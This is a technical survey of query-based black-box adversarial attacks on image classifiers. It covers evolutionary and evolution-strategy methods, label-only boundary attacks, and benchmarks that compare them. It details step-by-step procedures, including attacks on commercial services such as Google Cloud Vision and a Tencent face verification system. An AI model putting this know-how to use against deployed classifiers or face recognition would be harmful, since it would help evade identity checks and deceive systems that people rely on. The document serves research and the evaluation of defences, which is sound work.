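Some defences make gradients misleading to an attacker without eliminating adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence can round each pixel value by dropping three of its eight bits, which leaves 32 levels. A tiny change to the input then usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. GenAttack doesn't use gradients, and it can change each pixel value by up to 0.05. The gap between levels is only about 0.03, so its mutations can push a value from one level to the next.

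Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm against rounding, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation, which discards half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. They also attacked a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples made on other models.

| Target | Budget | Success | Queries |
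|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, fewer bits | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10, total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, fewer bits | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |

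The JPEG rows are less impressive than they look, because the attacker had three times the budget. A change of 0.15 is 38 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8. Total variance minimisation was the hardest defence to beat. Its random choices give the same picture a different score each time, so Alzantot and colleagues averaged 32 queries for every fitness value and counted a success only when the classifier returned the target label three times in a row. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%.

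Ensemble adversarial training only doubled the number of queries GenAttack needed. This defence is designed to stop transfer attacks, and it was the most effective one against them in a 2017 competition, but GenAttack queries the target directly and needs no surrogate model. The result is weak evidence about how well the stronger training of Mądry and colleagues would work, since they use PGD to make adversarial examples against the network they are training.

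### What later attacks changed

QuEry Attack replaced both the objective and the shape of the changes. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, accept any wrong label and minimise

$$s_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $s_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$, before it turns scores into probabilities, $y$ is the true class, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\lambda$ is 1. The first two terms measure how far the true class leads its closest rival. Lapid and colleagues added the last term because most of their adversarial images used the whole budget, and they wanted to prefer images closer to the original.

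The search begins with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that change each colour channel by the full budget. A mutation picks a square and adds plus or minus twice the budget to each of its colour channels. After clipping, every value in the square again differs from the original photograph by the full budget. On a CIFAR-10 image the square starts at 10 × 10 pixels and shrinks as the number of queries grows. The squares come from Square Attack, a random search, and suit convolutional networks, whose filters are also small squares.

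The stripes alone can be enough to fool a classifier. At a budget of 24/255, the median attack on Inception-v3 succeeded with the first query, before any evolution. At 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet pictures with a median of 276 queries. These numbers are not comparable with GenAttack's, which come from targeted attacks.

Lapid and colleagues also attacked two adversarially trained networks, using 200 images for each. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images at a budget of 12/255, with a median of 487 queries, and on 94.5% at 18/255. They call this breaking strongly defended models, but both budgets exceed the usual 8/255, so the result shows only that the protection weakens beyond that range. On ImageNet, 93.5% of attacks succeeded at 6/255, with a median of 1,187 queries.

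*POBA-GA* (2019) keeps the genetic algorithm but includes the size of the perturbation in the fitness, which Dong and colleagues describe as balancing the strength of the attack against the size of the change. With a weighted sum of this kind, the attacker must decide in advance how much weight to give size. Suppose three perturbations leave the true class with probabilities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.05, and have L2 sizes of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5. With a weight of 1 on size, the totals are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.55, and the search selects the first because its total is lowest, though it probably doesn't fool the classifier. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are 0.74, 0.52 and 0.35, and the search selects the last, which is the largest perturbation.

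A multi-objective attack avoids the choice by treating the two measures separately. One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A fourth perturbation with a probability of 0.45 and a size of 0.9 would be worse than the second one above on both measures, so the algorithm would drop it and return the other three as a set of trade-offs. Differential evolution needs only a new survival rule for this. A child replaces its parent if it dominates it, and if neither dominates, the algorithm can keep both and thin out the population later. Lapid and colleagues cite an attack by Prochazka and Neruda that minimises the class score and the distance from the original in this way. The attacker can then pick the smallest perturbation in the set that changes the label. The drawback is that the attack uses some queries on perturbations too weak to be useful.

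### Why crossover can ruin a working perturbation

GenAttack relies on crossover, which the one-pixel attack doesn't use, but it is doubtful that crossover helps. *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports better results from CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, than from a simple genetic algorithm. One likely reason is that a perturbation often works as a pattern, which crossover can break by mixing two patterns value by value.

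Consider an invented classifier that reads five values $a$ to $e$ of a perturbation and makes a mistake whenever

$$|a - b + c - d| + 3e \ge 3$$

The perturbations (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0) both score 4, so both work. A child that takes its first two values from one parent and the rest from the other is (1, −1, −1, 1, 0), which scores 0. If a coin toss decides the source of each of the four values that differ, there are 16 equally likely children, and 14 of them fail. The other two are copies of the parents. The problem is worse for longer patterns, since a random mixture of thousands of values almost never forms a pattern that works. It is smaller when the parents resemble each other, as they probably do in GenAttack once its six members descend from the same ancestor.

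### Joining two parents with a curve

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, replace the mixing with a path. Given two parent perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, they draw a quadratic Bézier curve between them:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2(1-t)\,t\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The curve runs from one parent to the other, and the control point $\delta_c$ bends it. Initially, $\delta_c$ is the average of the parents, which makes the curve a straight line. The attack then adjusts $\delta_c$ by gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss at several points along the curve.

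In the five-value example, the straight line fails because its midpoint is all zeros and scores 0. A control point of (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) bends the path into the fifth value, which neither parent changes. The midpoint becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which scores 3, and every other point on the curve scores more. The two working perturbations are therefore in one connected region, although the straight line between them leaves it.

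Kim and colleagues tested whether real classifiers have such regions. They ran PGD twice from different random starts to get two working perturbations, optimised the curve, and checked 50 points along it. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, all the points fooled the classifier when both perturbations belonged to the same image. They then tried the harder task of finding a single curve whose points fool the classifier on two images at once. For two images of the same class, 97.0% of the points did so on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on ImageNet. For images of different classes, the shares were 96.0% and 99.0%. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the CIFAR-10 shares fell to 62.3% for the same class and 77.9% for different classes.

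On ImageNet under the L-infinity budget, the straight line also stayed adversarial at every point for one image, but at only about a third of the points when two images shared a perturbation. So the curve matters in the shared case, but there is little evidence that it beats a line for a single image, which is what the evolutionary attack works on. The tests were also narrow, since the single images were all cats and each mixed pair was a cat and a dog.

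Kim and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the connection but do not claim to prove it. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, divides the space of images into many flat-sided cells and behaves as a linear function inside each. Its output changes continuously across the wall between two cells. So if a point on the wall is misclassified and not exactly on the border between labels, the points just to either side are misclassified too, and these regions can join up across many cells.

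### What the curve buys, and for whom

The full attack evolves a population of 30 perturbations as usual, but each pair of parents produces its children from a curve. The attack takes five gradient steps on the curve's control point, measuring the loss at $t$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It then scores six points on the finished curve and takes the best from each half as the two children. Kim and colleagues compared this with the same algorithm using ordinary value-by-value crossover. The table gives success rates and the average number of forward passes through the classifier, which they call queries.

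| Data and norm | Ordinary crossover | Bézier crossover |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, L1 | 33.3%, 20,143 | 100%, 340 |

The gradient steps make the attack white-box, while the version with ordinary crossover uses no gradients. The table therefore compares attacks that differ in both model access and crossover method. Kim and colleagues did not run the obvious control, an evolutionary attack with the same gradient steps but no curve. An attacker who can only send queries cannot use the method unless a surrogate model supplies the gradients.

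An attacker who has the weights could run PGD instead. Forty steps of PGD take about 40 forward and 40 backward passes, whereas one generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes. The extra computation helped little against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. MoCo-EA fooled it on 40.5% of the 8,703 images the network had labelled correctly, compared with 39.6% for PGD and 40.3% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The gap was wider on a sample of 100 ImageNet pictures, where MoCo-EA's success rate was 47% and PGD and AutoAttack both reached 38%.

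MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and PGD on 13.5%, against a network that first rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 0.2, which makes most gradients vanish. With no gradient to bend the curve, MoCo-EA's advantage presumably came from the population and its random mutations, which GenAttack also has. AutoAttack scored 0.0% in the same test, which may mean the set-up was faulty, because one of its component attacks is a random search that needs no gradients.

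Kim and colleagues also report that points on the curve carry over to other images better than the endpoints do. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget, an endpoint made for one image fooled the network on 20.3% of unseen images, while at least one of 50 points on the curve did so for 34.7%. This comparison gives the curve 50 attempts and the endpoint only one. On average, 12.7 of the 50 points worked on each unseen image, so a single point succeeded about 25% of the time, a modest gain over 20.3%. In a separate run that optimised the curve on 25 additional images of the same class, at least one point fooled the network on 58.2% of unseen images, compared with 18.2% for the endpoints.

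## How do evolution strategies attack with scores, or with labels alone?

An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution instead of using crossover. The distribution is usually a Gaussian centred on the current image, and the strategy moves it towards the better candidates. Natural evolution strategies (NES), as attackers use them, move only the centre of the distribution, while the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also changes its spread and shape.

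### A gradient from random samples

In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used NES to estimate the gradient so that they could run PGD against a model that reveals only its probabilities. They developed the attack further in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

Let $F(x)$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of "dog". NES replaces it with its average over a Gaussian cloud around the image:

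$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[F(x+\sigma u)\right]$$

Each $u$ is a list of independent random numbers, one per value in the image, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the cloud. To find the gradient of $J$, write the average as an integral over all images $\theta = x + \sigma u$, each weighted by its probability density $\pi(\theta|x)$:

$$J(x) = \int F(\theta)\,\pi(\theta|x)\,d\theta$$

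Moving $x$ changes the density but not the score of any particular image $\theta$. For a Gaussian, the gradient of the density is $\pi(\theta|x)\,(\theta - x)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\pi(\theta|x)\,u/\sigma$. Putting this into the integral gives

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma u)\,u\right]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $F$, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing random directions, querying the model along each one, and averaging the directions, with more weight on those that lead to higher scores.

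This plain average is very noisy. Suppose the score is about 0.2 throughout the cloud and $\sigma$ is 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used. Every sample then contributes roughly $200u$, whichever way $u$ points, and these large contributions drown the small differences between samples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore queried each direction together with its opposite. With $k$ such pairs, the estimate becomes

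$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Each difference cancels the 0.2 and any curvature that is the same on both sides. The remaining fraction is the slope of the score along $u_i$.

Take an image with only two values, and suppose the score near it is $0.2 + 2d_1 - d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes to the two values. The true gradient is (2, −1). With $\sigma = 0.01$, two random directions and four queries might give:

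| Direction $u$ | Score at $x+\sigma u$ | Score at $x-\sigma u$ | Slope | Slope × $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.215 | 0.185 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.180 | 0.220 | −2.0 | (0.8, −2.4) |

The average of the last column is (1.15, −0.83). Its length is wrong, but both signs are right, and PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the signs. Without the opposite queries, the same two directions would give (7.15, 16.18), whose second value has the wrong sign.

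The gradient estimate is much less accurate on real images. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each step on an ImageNet picture with 268,203 values. An estimate from 25 directions has a cosine of only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The bounds they cite apply to the estimate's length, not its direction. The attack still works because it takes many steps, each slightly aligned with the true gradient, and because momentum carries information from one step to the next.

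### What the estimate cost

In the 2017 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random wrong label for each of 1,000 images and allowed an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images with a mean of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2% of ImageNet images with a mean of 24,780. The median on ImageNet, which they reported in 2018, was 11,550, so a minority of difficult images accounted for many of the queries.

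Ilyas and colleagues then limited the attacker to the model's top label and its score. Such an attacker cannot start from a picture of skiers and raise the probability of "dog", because the model does not return that probability. The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog and alternated between raising the "dog" score and shrinking the permitted distance from the picture of skiers, always keeping "dog" as the top label. When the model returned no score, they made 50 copies of each candidate image with small random noise added, and used the share still labelled "dog" in place of the score.

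| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The substitute score multiplies the number of queries in each step by 50, to 2,500 per gradient estimate. Clarifai, a company that sold image classification, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack using all probabilities would cost about $22, and the median attack using labels alone about $6,500.

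Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. The service returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not add up to one, and Google had published no full list of the labels. They started from a picture of a dog and altered it until it looked like a photograph of skiers, within a budget of 0.1. The service labelled the result "dog" with a score of 91%, though it still listed snow, winter and ice further down. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) dates the test to December 2017 and estimates that it took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues showed only one targeted example, so the success rate is unknown, and the result applies only to the service as it was then.

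### How CMA-ES reshapes its cloud

NES uses a round cloud of fixed width. CMA-ES learns from each round of candidates how wide the cloud should be and in which directions to stretch it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the sampling step as

$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ is the step size and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the cloud's shape. The algorithm queries all $\lambda$ candidates and ranks them by fitness. It then moves the centre to a weighted average of roughly the better half:

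$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda}$$

where $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the candidate in place $i$ and the weights $w_i$ fall with rank and add up to one. With 23 candidates and the usual logarithmic weights, the best one gets about a quarter of the total. Only the order of the candidates matters, so doubling every fitness value would change nothing.

To set the step size, CMA-ES keeps an evolution path $p_\sigma$, a running total of the centre's recent moves in which older moves fade. If successive moves point the same way, the path grows longer than it would by chance, and the algorithm lengthens its steps. If the moves cancel out, the path is short and the algorithm shortens them:

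$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{N}(0,I)\|} - 1\right)\right)$$

The constants $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ control how quickly it reacts. A third update changes the covariance matrix, and *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) writes it as

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

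The last term stretches the cloud along the steps that did best in this generation. The middle term stretches it along a second evolution path, $p_c$. Because $yy^{\top}$ is the same for a step and its opposite, it does not distinguish a search that keeps going one way from one that goes back and forth. The path does, because it combines several steps and opposite steps cancel.

Suppose an image has two values, $C$ starts as the identity matrix, and the best step in a generation was (1.5, 1.5), which raises both values together. With all the weight on that step, $c_\mu = 0.2$ and the middle term left out, the new matrix is

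$$C = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}2.25 & 2.25\\ 2.25 & 2.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is now 1.70 in the direction that raises both values and 0.80 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other, so the next candidates will tend to raise or lower the two values together.

### Why the full matrix is impractical

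A 3 × 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of them. That is about 22.7 billion entries, which would fill roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Learning them would also take far too long, because the standard learning rate $c_1$ is about $2/n^2$ for $n$ values. Here that is $8.8 \times 10^{-11}$, so each generation would change the matrix by about one part in 11 billion.

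The usual remedy is to keep only the diagonal, which reduces storage to 150,528 numbers, one variance for each value. Learning can also be much faster. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) multiplies the learning rates by $(n+2)/3$, or about 50,000, when it uses a diagonal matrix. But the cloud can no longer tilt. In the two-value example, a diagonal matrix would keep the two entries of 1.25 and drop the two of 0.45, leaving a cloud that is larger but still round.

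Searching a coarse grid, as GenAttack does, can recover some of the correlations between pixels that a diagonal covariance matrix ignores, because each grid value then changes neighbouring pixels together. A 16 × 16 grid with three colours has 768 values, so a full covariance matrix would have only about 590,000 entries.

### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only labels cannot rank most small changes to a photograph, because they don't change the label. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes.

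The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begins with an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original photograph. The starting image can be random noise, or a picture of the target class if the attacker wants a particular label. The attack then repeats two moves:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and check that the label is still wrong.
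2. If it is, take a small step towards the original and check again.

Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack ended with a median squared change of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ per value, compared with $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for two strong gradient attacks. It can find changes about as small as a white-box attacker can, but it needs a great many queries.

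HopSkipJump, a later attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses its queries more efficiently. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, samples random changes around it, and uses the resulting labels to estimate the direction that leads away from the original class. It steps in that direction, then searches back towards the original image for a closer boundary point. It estimates the direction much as NES does, but from yes-or-no answers instead of scores.

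### One candidate at a time on faces

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used the simplest kind of CMA-ES, the (1+1) version, to attack face recognition systems using only the labels they return. Each generation has one parent and one child, and the child replaces the parent if it has the required label and is closer to the original face. The goal may be dodging, where the system fails to recognise a person, or impersonation, where it takes one person for another.

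They proved that ordinary Gaussian noise almost never produces such a child. If $d$ is the distance between the current image and the original, $n$ is the number of values, and $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ are the largest and smallest variances in $C$, the probability of an improvement is at most

$$\frac{4\,\lambda_{max}\,d^2}{\sigma^2\,\lambda_{min}^2\,n^2}$$

In high dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to the direction of the original, so it nearly always increases the distance $d$ to it. The face images have 112 × 112 pixels and 37,632 values, and $\sigma$ is 1% of $d$. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the probability that a step reduces the distance is at most about 1 in 35,000. The true probability is far lower, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose for Gaussian noise.

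Dong and colleagues therefore add a pull towards the original to every step. Their full attack works like this:

1. Start from noise for dodging, or from a photograph of the target person for impersonation.
2. Sample a step on a grid of 45 × 45 with three colours, using a diagonal covariance matrix.
3. Keep about one in 20 of the numbers, favouring those with a large variance, and set the rest to zero.
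4. Stretch the step to the size of the photograph and add $\mu(x - \tilde{x})$, where $x$ is the original, $\tilde{x}$ is the current image and $\mu$ is the strength of the pull.
5. Submit the result. If it is an improvement, move there and raise the variance of the numbers that contributed most.

After each round, the attack multiplies the strength of the pull, $\mu$, by $\exp(P - 1/5)$, where $P$ is the recent success rate. A success rate of 50% strengthens the pull by 35%, and a rate of 5% weakens it by 14%.

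The tests covered three face recognition models. For dodging against ArcFace, the most resistant of the three, the attack reduced the mean squared change to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ after 5,000 queries, about three steps per value on the scale of 0 to 255. The Boundary Attack was still at $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$, about 32 steps. By 100,000 queries the gap had almost closed, with the attack at $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and the Boundary Attack at $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$.

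Adapting the covariance matrix helped surprisingly little. On its own, it lowered the ArcFace figure at 10,000 queries from $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Choosing numbers by their variance brought the figure to $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The full method, which also uses the coarse grid, reached $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the grid probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Dong and colleagues also tried impersonation on a commercial face verification service run by Tencent, with ten pairs of faces and 10,000 queries each. Their attack made a mean squared change of $2.54 \times 10^{-3}$, compared with $1.63 \times 10^{-2}$ for the Boundary Attack. Their figure corresponds to about 13 steps per value, and is about 65 times the squared change their attack needed against ArcFace with the same number of queries.

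### A population on the boundary

Tajima and Ono's EvolBA combines the Boundary Attack with a full population. It uses a diagonal covariance matrix over all 150,528 values and samples 117 candidates around a point on the boundary. The centre moves towards candidates with a wrong label and away from those with the original label, so every query helps set the direction of the next step. The attack halves that step if it lands back in the original class, then uses binary search to move closer to the photograph.

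EvolBA can also start from a better image than noise. Tajima and Ono replaced the photograph's fine detail with that of a fractal, a pattern that repeats at many scales, until the label changed. The table gives the mean L2 distance from the original over 50 ImageNet pictures after 2,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries. The EvolBA column is for one of their two fractal starts.

| Model | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
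|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 16.16 / 6.24 / 2.94 | 16.11 / 5.70 / 3.28 | 75.81 / 9.57 / 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.58 / 6.61 / 3.62 | 19.21 / 5.82 / 3.07 | 65.50 / 11.05 / 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.42 / 3.62 / 1.82 | 50.32 / 41.15 / 31.48 | 75.70 / 8.62 / 2.05 |
| ViT | 21.49 / 6.58 / 3.08 | 21.35 / 6.23 / 3.37 | 72.22 / 9.90 / 3.65 |

EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack everywhere, by a wide margin at first. Its results against HopSkipJump are mixed. HopSkipJump was ahead on three of the four models at 10,000 queries and on ResNet-50 at the end, and EvolBA's final lead on VGG19 and ViT was about 10%. EvolBA's lead was much larger on Inception-v3, but HopSkipJump seems to have failed on many of the pictures there, since its distance was 31.48 and the older Boundary Attack reached 2.05. Tajima and Ono also tuned EvolBA's settings on VGG19, one of the four targets.

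### Widening the search and saving queries

An attack that starts from a wrongly labelled image must use queries to move back towards the original photograph. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, a CMA-ES attack that starts from the photograph itself. DACES minimises the L2 distance plus a very large penalty for any candidate that keeps the original label.

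At the start, every candidate usually keeps the original label and gets the same penalty. The ranking then depends only on distance, so the algorithm would favour the smallest changes and settle on the unaltered photograph. DACES avoids this by holding the centre still and multiplying the step size by a constant factor each generation until enough candidates have a wrong label. Duwe and colleagues write that one out of 23 is enough, but the printed rule requires two, because it keeps widening the search while at least 95% of the candidates keep the original label, and 22 out of 23 is 95.7%. Either way, the attack finds the boundary with a fairly small change, and CMA-ES then runs normally.

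A population of 23 would ordinarily cost 23 queries per generation. DACES spends fewer while the candidates are far from the boundary:

- At first it queries only the candidate closest to the photograph. If that one has a wrong label, the attack assumes that the others do too and ranks them by distance.
- Once the closest candidate has kept the original label, the attack queries the six best candidates and assumes that the rest have a wrong label.
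- When three quarters of those six have crossed back into the original class, it queries all 23.

The assumptions can be wrong, but they let CMA-ES run for 80% more generations on the same budget. On ImageNet, DACES also searches a coarse grid and copies each number to a block of pixels.

Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four attacks: HopSkipJump, Dong and colleagues' attack, CGBA and Triangle Attack. The last two use the geometry of the boundary. CGBA searches along a semicircle between the photograph and a boundary point, and Triangle Attack draws triangles between the photograph and successive adversarial images. Each attack could make 30,000 queries per picture, on 200 pictures for each network. Each score in the table is the size of the change summed over the whole run, in thousands, so a low score means the attack found small changes early. The ImageNet average covers seven networks,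 three of them adversarially trained, and the CIFAR-100 average covers four.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | ImageNet average | CIFAR-100 average | Seconds per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 107.7 | 90.3 | 214.4 | 146.3 | 40.8 | 25.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 123.0 | 85.0 | 218.0 | 186.1 | 36.1 | not comparable |
| CGBA | 377.8 | 78.9 | 103.2 | 303.5 | 32.0 | 75.2 |
| Triangle Attack | 191.1 | 161.8 | 381.0 | 257.2 | 85.3 | 126.0 |
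| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 213.7 | 161.2 | 380.0 | 255.2 | 90.8 | 300.5 |

DACES has the best ImageNet average because it does reasonably well on every network. It came first on the four ResNets, including the two adversarially trained ones, but on ViT, CGBA needed less than half as much change as DACES. On CIFAR-100, DACES did not come first on any network, and on ResNet-50 it scored 21.2 against HopSkipJump's 5.5 (lower is better). Duwe and colleagues' claim of the best average performance on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 therefore holds only if the two are pooled. They also left out EvolBA, which had already used CMA-ES with a large population and labels alone.

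The difference in running time comes mostly from how the attacks use a graphics processor. The (1+1) version must wait for each answer before it makes the next candidate, while DACES can submit a whole population at once. HopSkipJump ran on an ordinary processor, where it took 4,743 seconds per picture against 4,332 for DACES. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA took about the same time, at 23.6 and 23.8 seconds. These times matter most to a developer who tests a model on their own machine. Someone attacking a remote service would gain less, because their speed depends on how quickly the service answers.

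Duwe and colleagues also took the smallest change that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet picture, and these changes had an average L2 distance of 1.44. Without DACES the average rose to 2.26, so on some pictures DACES found much smaller changes than any of the other four attacks.

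## Does evolutionary search beat simpler search?

An evolutionary attack uses queries to maintain a population, to perform crossover or sampling, and to adapt its own settings. A simpler search keeps one altered image, tries one random change at a time and keeps the change if it helps. SPOOF, the greedy search for fooling images, works this way and roughly matched evolution with the same number of queries. For attacks on real photographs, the standard simple alternatives are SimBA and Square Attack, both score-based.

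### Two searches that keep a single image

SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues published in 2019, works through directions that are all at right angles to one another. In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 directions.

1. Pick at random a direction the attack has not yet tried.
2. Move the image a fixed step $s$ along it and query the model. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the move.
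3. Otherwise move the image by $s$ the opposite way and query again, keeping that move if it helps.
4. If neither helps, leave the image alone. Go back to step 1 until the label changes.

Testing each direction takes one or two queries. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the perturbation after $k$ kept moves has an L2 size of at most $s\sqrt{k}$, where $s$ is the step size. With a step of 0.2, a hundred kept moves give a size of at most 2.0. A second version uses the wave patterns of JPEG compression as its directions. A smooth wave shifts broad areas of the picture together, much as GenAttack's coarse grid does.

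Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020), works as follows under an L-infinity budget ε:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose at random whether the whole square sits ε above the original photograph or ε below it.
3. Query the result and compute the margin, which is the true class's score minus the score of its closest rival.
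4. If the margin has shrunk, keep the new square. If not, restore the old values.
5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the margin falls below zero.

The attack changes every value by the full amount the budget allows, except where clipping to the legal range reduces the change. It does this for the same reason as FGSM. QuEry Attack uses the same stripes and squares but adds a population of candidate images.

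### Many attacks under one protocol

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query attacks under the same rules. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 pictures, one per class, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, or 100,000 for targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, Square Attack did best of the five score-based random searches, which include SimBA.

The evolution strategy NES did badly, succeeding on 79% of pictures at a budget of 32/255, where every other score-based attack reached 100%. At 1/255, Square Attack succeeded on 31%, level with the best attack in the benchmark, which, unlike Square Attack, used surrogate models. Among the random searches that use only labels, RayS came first, ahead of an evolutionary attack. RayS flips the signs of whole blocks of the perturbation and keeps a flip if it brings the decision boundary nearer.

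BlackboxBench includes no genetic algorithm or differential evolution, so it provides little evidence about populations or crossover. Its query averages also cover only the images on which an attack succeeded. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 easy images at 100 queries each and fails on 50 hard ones, while another succeeds on all 100, using 100 queries for each easy image and 5,000 for each hard one. The averages are 100 and 2,550, so the weaker attack looks about 25 times as efficient. Readers need the success rate as well as the average to compare attacks.

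Zheng and colleagues also repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 pictures. The rankings held and the averages barely changed, but results for individual pictures varied widely. Some pictures resisted every attack or needed a great many queries, apparently because they lie far from any decision boundary. The result of a comparison on a few dozen pictures can therefore depend on which ones the researchers draw.

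### Comparisons that mislead

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and reran some of them. They mainly object that researchers compare attackers who know different things. One attack, ODS-RGF, uses gradients from surrogate models to choose the directions in which it probes the target. Its inventors had reported that it beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They built adversarial images on the surrogates, submitted those to the target first, and ran Square Attack only on the images that failed to fool it.

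| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates, then Square Attack | yes | 100% | 117 |

The surrogates made plain random search about twenty times as efficient, a far larger gain than the choice of search method seems to give. BlackboxBench is consistent with this, since its best score-based and label-only attacks all use surrogates.

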